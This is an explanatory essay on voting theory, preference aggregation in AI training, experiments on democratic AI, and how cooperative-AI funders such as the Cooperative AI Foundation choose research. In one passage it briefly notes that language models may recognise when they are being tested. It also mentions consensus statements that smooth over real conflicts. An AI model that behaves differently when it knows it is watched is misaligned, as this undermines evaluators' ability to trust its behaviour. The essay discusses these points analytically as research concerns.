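Under each rule, withdrawing a losing option changes the winner, even though nobody has changed their mind about the remaining options. Whoever decides what goes on the ballot can therefore decide the result.

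In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of problem is general. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and set four conditions for them. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. The collective ranking should cover every pair of options and contain no circles. If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking should too. And the collective ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which one particular person's preferences always prevail.

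Groups can still make reasonable collective decisions, even though the theorem rules out a perfect method of combining rankings. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax the last condition and let other options affect how two options compare. All three rules in the table do this. We can then ask which rule's faults matter least for the decision at hand.

People's preferences may also have enough structure to avoid a circle. The mixed system lies between the other two, but four households rank it last. If those four ranked it second, it would beat the meeting 15 to 8 and the mediator 14 to 9, and the circle would disappear. A discussion that persuaded people to see the options as points on one line could make a majority decision coherent, even if they still disagreed about which option was best.

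Arrow's theorem also concerns only rankings. If we could compare how much each household would gain or lose, as some welfare functions require, we could use more rules. The theorem doesn't cover who should vote, or whether some matters should be put to a vote at all.

### Votes inside an AI system

These problems already arise when companies train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns from their judgements to score responses, and the first model learns to produce responses that score well. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the method assumes a single true score behind everyone's judgements. If people disagree because they have different values, the training combines their views in a way that nobody chose.

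Some standard versions implicitly use the Borda count, which handles near-identical options badly. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this problem with a simpler rule, under which the option ranked first by the most people wins. If 52 per cent of a town want a meeting and 48 per cent want a mediator, the meeting wins. But if Saturday and Sunday meetings are listed separately, each may get 26 per cent, and the mediator wins. This problem matters in practice because a chatbot can easily produce many nearly identical responses.

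People can also exaggerate their ratings. Suppose three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6, and the developer averages the ratings to get 5. If the first person gives it 0 instead, the average drops to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating wouldn't help them. But the median also doesn't reflect how strongly that person objects, which matters if the response is dull for two people and humiliating for the third.

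Conitzer and colleagues propose making explicit how people's judgments are combined. Jurors could rank the responses to each question, and a published voting rule could combine their rankings into one. Or a model could predict how each member of a representative sample would rate a response and combine those predictions. The second approach is cheaper, but predicting Carol's vote does not obtain her consent, and she cannot change the prediction by arguing against it. A system could also give several typical answers to a contested question instead of choosing one.

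They also mention building different AI systems for groups with different values. However, this could divide people unnecessarily, and the systems might conflict when they interact. Two mediators that followed different villages' rules would face the problem of normative disagreement.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research identifying conditions under which training methods provably violate desirable properties of voting rules. It also argues that alignment has features that classical social choice theory misses, so developers cannot simply adopt an existing voting rule.

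### Experiments with fair procedures

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at DeepMind, later Google DeepMind, published three experiments testing parts of these ideas with people. The AI systems they used are now old, but the experimental designs still show what such procedures can establish.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had an AI system design a rule for sharing money. More than 4,000 people took part, in groups of four. They received equal or unequal sums and decided how much to put into a common fund, which then grew by 60 per cent. The groups tried two ways of sharing out the fund and voted for the one they preferred.

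Suppose one player starts with 10 coins, three others start with 2 each, and all four contribute 2. The fund grows from 8 to 12.8. An equal split gives each player 3.2, and so does a split in proportion to the coins contributed. But if shares are proportional to the fraction of their own coins that players gave, the richer player, who gave a fifth, gets 0.8 and the others get 4 each. The AI system learned a rule close to this last one from simulated players and voters. Its rule also returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. The rule won majority votes against several standard alternatives.

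The vote shows that the rule was popular, but a popular rule may not be fair. In the unequal groups, three players had less than the fourth, so a rule that favoured those three could win without the richest player's support. The researchers also chose winning votes as the system's goal. If they had told it to find a rule that no player strongly opposed, it might have designed a different one.

The veil of ignorance addresses part of this problem by having people choose without knowing who would gain. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. People joined a group in which some members were better placed than others to gather wood, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could either raise the group's total by helping those already well placed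 or give priority to the worst-off.

People who did not know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the difference. Those who chose without knowing their position mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to keep to it in a later round, when they knew their position and might have gained by switching.

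This is fairly good evidence that people make less self-serving choices because they don't know their own position, but weaker evidence about disagreements over value. Rawls's veil also hides people's moral beliefs, but an experimenter cannot make participants forget theirs. Everyone in the game was also gathering the same wood, so nobody had to weigh wood against something else. If Anna and Carol did not know which house they would live in, Anna might still want her evenings back and Carol might still want to be heard.

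Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) came closer to the village's problem in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Across their studies, 5,734 people in Britain discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected one. The members then criticised it, and the system produced a revised version in the same way.

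Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions directly. People also moved closer together in a test with a sample chosen to resemble the British population. The revised statements gave critics' views more prominence, but support for the majority position still tended to grow.

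A preference of 56 per cent is a modest advantage, and it may partly reflect clear writing. People can also endorse a statement without changing their values. Two people can sign "the village should respect tradition and save time where possible" and still disagree about the mediator. The criticism in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* applies to any such system, because a statement most people like can hide a conflict they needed to see. A minority report beside the group statement would reduce this risk.

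### What a vote or agreement can settle

All three experiments measured participants' choices, and the result of such a procedure carries most weight for the people who took part. Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone an AI system affects and choose a representative sample, with other people speaking for small children and animals. A British sample may suit a British question, but it could not decide what benefits everyone. Even a perfectly representative sample of living people would leave out those not yet born.

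The choice of options matters as much as the sample. The wood gatherers could choose between two principles, but not reject the assistant or propose a third. The village's majorities are circular, so if the company that sells the mediator also writes the ballot, it could change the result by leaving out the mixed system or listing the meeting twice. Letting the villagers add options would make this harder, but would not prevent every trick.

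We also need to know why people agreed. Carol might vote for the mediator because Anna convinced her, because she is tired of arguing, or because Anna's family owns the road to her house. Her vote would look the same in each case. A secret ballot would help if she felt pressure from Anna's family, and a second vote some months later would help if she was tired of arguing. It would be harder to tell whether she was convinced by a good reason or just a well-written one, especially if the AI system that wrote it had learned which statements people tend to approve.

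People who lose a fair vote still have claims. If 13 households prefer the mediator and 10 prefer the mixed system, the majority could use the mediator for every dispute. But if 23 similar disputes arise over several years, it could instead use the mediator for 13 and the mixed system for 10. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on a theory by Broome to argue that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and that some randomness in automated decisions can help. If the villagers cannot divide the disputes this way, a weighted lottery would give the minority a chance of getting the system it prefers. Randomness seems especially relevant when one AI system makes thousands of similar decisions, because a fixed rule could make the same people lose every time.

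However, the number of votes is a poor measure of a claim's strength. A household whose language the mediator handles badly has more at stake than a neighbour who just finds meetings dull. And some claims should not depend on a vote or a lottery at all. If the mediator repeatedly approved drainage that flooded Carol's house, giving her a one-in-23 chance of staying dry would not make that fair. The village would owe her protection from the flooding, an explanation she could challenge, and a way to reopen the decision.

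## How should researchers and funders choose what to work on?

Years before a village can vote on an AI mediator, researchers and funders decide whether mediators are worth researching, usually without hearing from the people who will have to live with the results. Their decisions limit later votes, because a village can't choose a tool that was never developed.

### How the Cooperative AI Foundation chooses

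The Cooperative AI Foundation looks for research that is important, neglected and tractable. Research is important if it is likely to contribute to cooperative intelligence for the benefit of all, neglected if it would probably not happen otherwise, and tractable if researchers can expect to make progress.

These criteria are popular among effective altruists, who sometimes turn them into a calculation. Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth £500 million, the world spends £10 million a year on it, and a 10 per cent increase in spending would solve 1 per cent of it. A grant of £1 million is a 10 per cent increase, so its benefit is worth £5 million. If the world already spent £100 million a year, the same grant would be a 1 per cent increase and its benefit would be worth only £500,000. The foundation treats the criteria as a guide rather than a formula. The hard part of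 the calculation is estimating the £500 million, which requires deciding whose gains and losses to count and how to add them up.

A funder that chooses neglected work over work the market already supports will tend to help people with less money, provided it knows about their problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually find money elsewhere. Companies will pay to develop a better negotiating agent for Anna the dealer, but they have little reason to help Edith sell her eggs by telephone.

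In the same guidelines, the foundation uses "societally beneficial" to mean having good consequences for humanity on a very large scale, for example from software that helps vast populations make decisions together, or from research on avoiding the most severe conflicts involving AI systems. It is less interested in coordination between self-driving cars because the application is narrower. But a project's scale doesn't tell us whether everyone it reaches will gain. For example, software that sets rents could reach every tenant in a country without benefiting all of them.

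The foundation also prefers problems in which agents have different objectives, because it believes the most important failures of cooperation happen there. This directs researchers towards situations where someone may lose. For example, a proposal about negotiators who each want a larger share is more likely to get funding than one about robots that all want to find survivors in a collapsed building.

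The Cooperative AI Foundation's two priority areas for 2025 were the study of capabilities relevant to cooperation and the study of propensities. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Anna's agent may be able to invent a rival seller but never do so. Applicants can also propose to study whether a capability is desirable, and whether anyone can develop the beneficial capabilities before the others.

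A funder might pay for research on behaviour it hopes agents will avoid, such as coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) awarded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop practical measures of the capabilities behind coercion and to model the risks at different levels of capability. Some of these capabilities, such as making commitments credible, also help agents cooperate, so a developer cannot simply remove them all. A good measure could warn a developer when an agent becomes dangerous, but a less careful developer could use it as a score to maximise.

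The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists 27 properties that may help predict what happens when agents interact, including altruism, coerciveness, impartiality and the tendency to keep promises. It does not claim that any of them is desirable, because that depends on an agent's other properties and on where it is used. Keeping a promise when breaking it would bring more gain is good for Ben if the promise is to clear the ditch, but bad for the buyers if two sellers have promised each other to charge 55. Looking for Pareto improvements can also harm outsiders when an agent considers only the people taking part in the negotiation.

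The list is meant to replace some experiments with games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. These games are probably in language models' training data, and the models may recognise that they are being tested. An agent may also cooperate only because it lacks the strategic skill to work out what it could gain by cheating. Testing one property at a time, in many different tasks, should make it easier to tell why an agent behaves as it does. It is still hard to predict future agents' propensities from those of current models, because developers now train models to be helpful and harmless but may train future agents for other purposes.

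In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and several partners offered researchers up to $10 million to study the risks of large networks of agents that belong to different people and companies (*$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The partners include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation; Google DeepMind, an AI company; and ARIA, a British government funding agency. The money is for realistic test environments; the science of agent networks; systems for identity, reputation and commitment; and methods of oversight and control.

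The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals. They are fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, feasibility, team, cost, and any requirements of individual funders. None concerns who would gain or lose. Potential impact means advancing scientific understanding or making risks easier to understand, evaluate or control.

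This may be reasonable for a call about safety, since the failure of a large network of agents could hurt almost everyone. But control over agents also benefits whoever has it. A method for monitoring agents could help a regulator catch sellers who fix prices, or help a platform block shopping agents that would save its customers money.

### Developing the safer skills first

The foundation's main answer to dual-use capabilities is differential progress, which means making faster progress on capabilities that reliably raise social welfare than on dual-use ones. Clifton and Martin (2022) argued in a seminar for the foundation, *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, that it could achieve its mission only by concentrating on the first kind. They added that researchers would have to define and measure cooperative intelligence rigorously to know whether they were succeeding. Jesse Clifton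 has since become a trustee of the foundation and works for Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's donor.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to technology in general. It starts with climate change, where developing low-emission technologies early can prevent harm. It describes how one technology can make another less dangerous, either by reducing its risks, as a filter does for a chimney, or by replacing it, as a wind farm does for a coal-fired power station. Governments and funders can therefore reduce harm by changing the order in which technologies arrive, even if they cannot stop any of them.

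The foundation's online course gives the example of fast cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends on how long drivers have the cars before they have the belts. Timing can matter in the same way for the two sellers and their buyers. Suppose the sellers get software that keeps the price at 55, and the buyers wait another five years for an agent that can bargain for all of them and bring the price back to 10. The buyers lose 3,037.5 a week, or about 790,000 over the five years. If both technologies arrived together, the buyers might lose nothing. A funder with no power over the pricing software could still help by paying for the buyers' agent early.

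This kind of progress is measured by how much one skill improves relative to another. A project that makes honest communication much easier and deception slightly easier could therefore count as a success, even though it also helps liars. Whether we should welcome it depends on how much damage the extra deception does, as well as on which skill improved more.

### Which skills favour cooperation over coercion?

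*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) draws on Dafoe and colleagues for examples of communication tools that may help honest people more than liars, such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. If Anna and Ben share a well, a sealed meter lets Anna prove how little water she took and makes false claims harder. But these tools can also help criminals or price-fixing sellers rely on each other.

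Some ways of making commitments may also be safer than others. Anna's agent did not need Ben's agreement to bind itself to refuse less than £90. Suppose agents could bind themselves only through multilateral contracts, which take effect once everyone bound by them has signed. Anna and Ben could still agree to clear the ditch, because each wants the other's signature. But Anna's demand for £90 would not be binding without Ben's signature, and nor would a threat by Ben to block the ditch unless she paid him be binding without hers.

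Such contracts protect the people who sign them better than they protect anyone else. The two sellers could sign one to keep their price at 55. Anna and Ben could sign one to block Dan's part of the ditch unless he pays them. Requiring a signature from everyone affected would prevent this, but it would also give each of them a veto. Smugglers, for example, could stop two police forces from sharing information by refusing to sign.

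Talk may be safer still if the listener can ignore it. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Cheap talk can be enough when people mainly need to coordinate. If Anna tells Ben that she is booking the digger for the late week, he has good reason to believe her and do the same, because both get nothing if they book different weeks. Cheap talk is much less useful for threats, because Anna can ignore Ben's threat to block the ditch unless he has bound himself to carry it out.

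In simple models with one speaker and one listener, a listener who correctly judges how reliable a message is cannot expect to lose by hearing it, since she could always act as if she had heard nothing. But real listeners make mistakes, and an agent that has learned what Ben finds credible can exploit his mistakes. Outsiders such as the buyers lack this protection even in theory, because they cannot ignore a message that one seller sends to the other.

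A funder might therefore favor research on joint contracts and on checking claims over research on one-sided commitments and persuasion. This seems a sensible way to protect Anna and Ben from each other, but it would do little for Carol. To protect her, the funder might also support research on agents that notice when an agreement affects someone who has not signed it.

### What makes differential progress difficult

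To put technologies in a better order, someone has to be able to foresee their effects and change when they arrive. Before the first car accidents, for example, it might have been hard to predict how much seat belts would matter. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that there is no clear answer yet to the important question of what a better order would look like in cooperative AI.

Judging the effects of past grants is also hard. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, explains that research often takes years to have a measurable effect and that it was too early to judge the long-term impact of many of the foundation's grants. The foundation knows how many people attended its summer school and whether they left more motivated, but these figures don't measure whether someone like Carol is better off.

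The foundation's course recommends caution because researchers often cannot undo a publication. It advises them to consider the risks whenever they choose a direction and to consult colleagues who care about safety. This helps them avoid obvious mistakes, but delay can also hurt people, for example if villagers wait ten years for a mediator that would have settled their disputes. Colleagues from the same field may also overlook the same outsiders that the researchers do.

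Even with perfect forecasts, researchers and funders would need to choose a welfare function to judge whether a capability would "raise social welfare". The foundation wants capabilities that do so in a wide range of environments, but whether a capability meets this test can depend on the welfare function. Suppose a negotiating agent raises the total benefit in 100 different markets but lowers the income of the poorest person in each. A planner who adds up benefits would call the agent robustly good, while one who looks at the worst-off would call it robustly bad.

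*Welfare Diplomacy* applies the idea of differential progress to a test by rewarding cooperation among all players. A board game has no outsiders, so the players are everyone whose benefit counts. In a real-world test, someone has to decide first whose benefit counts.

Researchers and funders could look for advances that people with very different values would welcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) takes this approach to the risk that powerful technologies will arrive before society has worked out how to use them well. It suggests promoting philosophical sophistication, a cosmopolitan outlook and better institutions for cooperation, as well as research on AI itself. Many groups could gain from such progress without first agreeing on a welfare function, but they would still need to agree on one when a grant helps some of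 them and hurts others.

### Three projects and three groups

Suppose a funder can afford one of three projects. Project A would develop better negotiating agents, which only companies and wealthier households could afford. Project B would develop a free mediator. Project C would let people without agents trade with everyone else by telephone. The table shows the expected change for each group. The three groups start equally well off, so the group with the smallest change ends up worst off.

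| Project | Companies | Households with agents | Households without agents | Sum | Worst-off | Sum if the third group counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −6 | 14 | −6 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 17 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 26 |

A reviewer who adds up the benefits will choose A, while one who looks at the worst-off will choose B. A third may think society has treated households without agents unfairly, give their gains and losses triple weight, and choose C.

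B is never last. It reaches 79 per cent of the best available score under the first rule, 100 per cent under the second and 65 per cent under the third. Under the worst-off rule, C reaches only a third of the best score and A is worse than funding nothing. If the three reviewers have to agree, B looks like a good compromise.

This robustness depends on which views we include. If a fourth reviewer gives the third group's gains and losses a weight of 1.25, B comes last with 11.75, behind A with 12.5 and C with 12. No weight on the third group would put B first. A scores highest below a weight of about 1.29, and C does above it.

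If the funder can divide its money and the benefits grow in proportion to it, spending 35 per cent of the budget on A and 65 per cent on C would change the three groups' positions by 4.15, 4.15 and 3.1. Every group would gain slightly more than from B. This works only if C helps the same households that A hurts. If C helps other people without agents instead, the group's average hides serious losses among those households.

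The result also depends on which projects are proposed. If nobody had proposed C, B would rank below A under the sum. If someone proposed a fourth project, D, identical to A except that companies and households with agents each give 5 to households without them, the changes would be 5, 5 and 4. D is better than B for every group and under every rule in the table, so B is a safe choice only if nobody has thought of D.

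Because B is robust, a funder who has to decide soon can infer that none of these three reviewers has a strong reason to object to it, given these three projects. The evidence that B benefits everyone is the three positive numbers in its row, if we trust them, rather than its robustness. C has three positive numbers as well. The numbers are forecasts, and an error in them could matter as much as a change of rule. If the third group lost more than 9 from A instead of 6, B would have the highest sum.

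The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) reports that it gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard University $233,264 to study how an AI system could learn what several people want from their behaviour and follow a policy that benefits them as a group. The project compares two ways of combining their preferences, voting and the Nash product. Its results might help a funder combine the reviewers' rankings, but the funder would still have to choose the reviewers.

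### How to bring in other perspectives

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked what research a society would choose if it chose well. He imagined a discussion among people who represent the society's different perspectives. They first learn what each line of research might achieve and what the other participants need, and this changes what they want. They then look for an agenda they can all accept, and vote if they cannot find one. Kitcher calls science well ordered if it pursues the questions these people would choose, within moral limits on how researchers work.

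Kitcher distinguishes this ideal from a simple vote, in which people might reject valuable research because they know too little about it. He and James Flory later used the ideal to argue that medical research neglects diseases that mainly affect poor countries. In our example, the companies' representative would have to learn what Project A does to people without agents before saying what the companies want. Learning this might be enough for someone to suggest Project D. But nobody can hold the full discussion, so a funder who relies on the ideal has to guess its outcome, and may guess that it would match the funder's own view.

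Funders can also split their budget, an approach Holden Karnofsky described in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, as worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable but plausible beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping people alive today or reducing risks to future generations. A funder who finds several worldviews plausible gives substantial money to the causes each one favours. This makes sense if the first million spent on a cause usually does more good than the tenth, and the funder avoids wasting the whole budget if one worldview is mistaken.

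However, projects chosen under different worldviews can undo each other's work. Suppose the funder gives each of the first three reviewers a third of the budget, and benefits again grow in proportion to funding. The groups' changes are then 5, 5 and about 1.7. A's share leaves households without agents worse off by 2, and C's share makes them better off by about 2.7, so three quarters of C's benefit to them only offsets A's harm. The reviewer who cares most about the worst-off and the one who cares most about the third group would both have preferred to spend everything on B. A rule against funding projects that undo each other's work would help, though it would also give each reviewer some power over the others' money.

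The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose the sum has 40 delegates, the worst-off rule has 30 and the rule with triple weight has 30. If each delegate votes for their favourite project, A wins with 40 votes. If they compare two projects at a time, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 70 to 30.

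If one theory held 51 seats, it could win every ordinary vote. Bostrom therefore suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning matched its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes wins in the end. A small delegation can then bargain, for example by offering its support on a question that matters more to the others. This can produce compromises that splitting the budget would not. But a funder usually has to imagine the delegates, and may imagine them badly. The funder also decides which theories get seats, and one who has never heard of the village's reasons for keeping its meeting will not seat anyone to defend them.

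People who may be affected can also join the review panel. The James Lind Alliance in British medical research offers a model. It brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. A 2015 study by Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with the treatments in trials registered between 2003 and 2012. Drugs made up 18 per cent of the treatments in the priorities, 37 per cent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. Patients and clinicians were much more interested in treatments such as physical and psychological therapy.

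Such a panel can report losses that nobody else has thought of, which an imagined discussion or parliament cannot do reliably. Carol, for example, would know about her garden. But two or three members cannot speak for everyone in their position, and they may defer to the scientists around them. Choosing members also requires knowing who will be affected, which is often unclear in basic research. People who are not yet born cannot serve on a panel, so an imagined delegate may be the best way to represent them.

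The Cooperative AI Foundation relies mainly on experts. In 2024, a group of senior researchers from outside the foundation made the final recommendations to its trustees, partly to avoid leaving decisions to very few people. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) explains that the foundation moved this task to its staff because the outside researchers had other priorities, the group's members changed from round to round, and nobody was directly accountable for the decisions. Advisers can still comment and make independent recommendations.

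Staff who see the results of earlier decisions may well make better ones. But the change gives fewer people influence over which views count, and even the earlier committee consisted of researchers rather than people who might lose from the research. The foundation's priorities may soon change again. It wrote in 2026 that even its understanding of cooperative AI might need to evolve. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the foundation's first chief executive in October.

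### Why leave researchers free?

All these methods depend on someone being able to predict roughly what a project will lead to, but even the researcher can be sincerely wrong about who will benefit. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy took comfort in the belief that number theory had no use in war. Cryptographers later used it to develop the encryption that protects bank payments, military messages and criminals' plans.

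The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists make the best progress when they choose their own problems and adjust to each other's results. He compared them to people working on a huge jigsaw puzzle, each watching the others and looking for the next piece that fits. He thought a central authority would only slow them down. The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts part of this argument, observing that "great research is frequently driven by intrinsic curiosity" and that nobody can easily predict which directions will matter most.

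OpenAI gave a related reason for putting $7.5 million into an independent research fund in February 2026. It wanted to support work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped improving, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A funder that supports only what current reviewers consider important has little protection against their shared mistakes.

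Letting researchers choose freely also creates bias, though. They are curious about problems they have heard of, and their careers depend on results that colleagues admire. More of them may be drawn to a new algorithm for negotiation than to how Edith can keep selling eggs. If a field's members come from a few universities and companies, they will probably not be curious about everyone's problems.

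In 2024 the foundation deliberately kept its call for proposals as broad as possible, and a large majority of the proposals did not concern cooperative AI as it understood the field. It funded three projects for about £660,000, less than half of what it had planned to spend on grants. For 2025 it named specific research areas and required applicants to choose from them. This may produce better applications, but a researcher whose idea fits none of the areas now has to persuade the foundation to add one to a later call.

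It seems reasonable to give researchers more freedom the further they are from a working product. A proof about when contracts can sustain cooperation may have uses nobody can foresee, and publishing it harms no one directly. A finished program that negotiates with tenants has a fairly predictable effect on them, so its developers should be able to explain why that effect is acceptable. A funder could also reserve part of its budget for projects that reviewers find original but disagree about.

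### Questions for a reviewer

We can try some questions on a project the foundation is funding. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University received $213,707 for research from 2024 to 2027 on AI that supports negotiators in humanitarian crises. Her project combines agents that learn strategies for forming coalitions with language models that extract information from the files of past negotiations. She plans to test the system with ordinary people in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators.

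A reviewer might start by asking whether the work would happen anyway. The residents of a besieged town cannot pay for software, and the market for humanitarian negotiation is small, so this project probably wouldn't, which counts in its favor.

Next, the reviewer needs to find out who will be affected besides those negotiating. If an aid organisation negotiates with an armed group over access to the town, the residents depend on the result but do not take part. People in a neighbouring town may also be affected if the agreement sends trucks past them or leaves the armed group free to attack elsewhere. The reviewer could ask the researchers to include such people in the invented scenarios and give them losses of their own.

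The reviewer also needs a baseline. Suppose negotiators would get 40 trucks of food into the town without the system. With it, they reach an agreement on 60 trucks, but the armed group keeps 10. The residents receive 50 trucks, which is 10 more than without the system, 50 more than if no food arrived, and 10 fewer than under a fair baseline in which nobody takes food from civilians. The researchers could report all three comparisons, because the gain of 10 trucks alone may hide that the agreement also feeds the armed group.

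The project is designed for negotiations with several goals, so someone has to decide how much each goal matters. A system that maximises the total food delivered might send everything to the districts that are easiest to reach. The reviewer could ask for results under at least two rules, such as the total delivered and the amount reaching the worst-supplied district, and ask who will choose between them in a real crisis.

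It also matters who else could use the system. An armed group with a copy might work out which concessions the aid organisation usually makes and demand all of them. The files of past negotiations may also contain names, routes and promises made in confidence. Research on extracting this information therefore helps both sides unless the aid organisation can control who has access.

Finally, the reviewer should ask how the researchers would notice that someone was losing. Frontline negotiators can tell them whether the system saves time and suggests good proposals. People who have lived through a siege might notice other problems, such as that a convoy on a fixed day attracts thieves, and a few of these people could advise on the scenarios before the tests begin. If the researchers have no good plan for keeping the files safe, the foundation could pay for tests with invented cases and hold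 back the money for real ones until they do.
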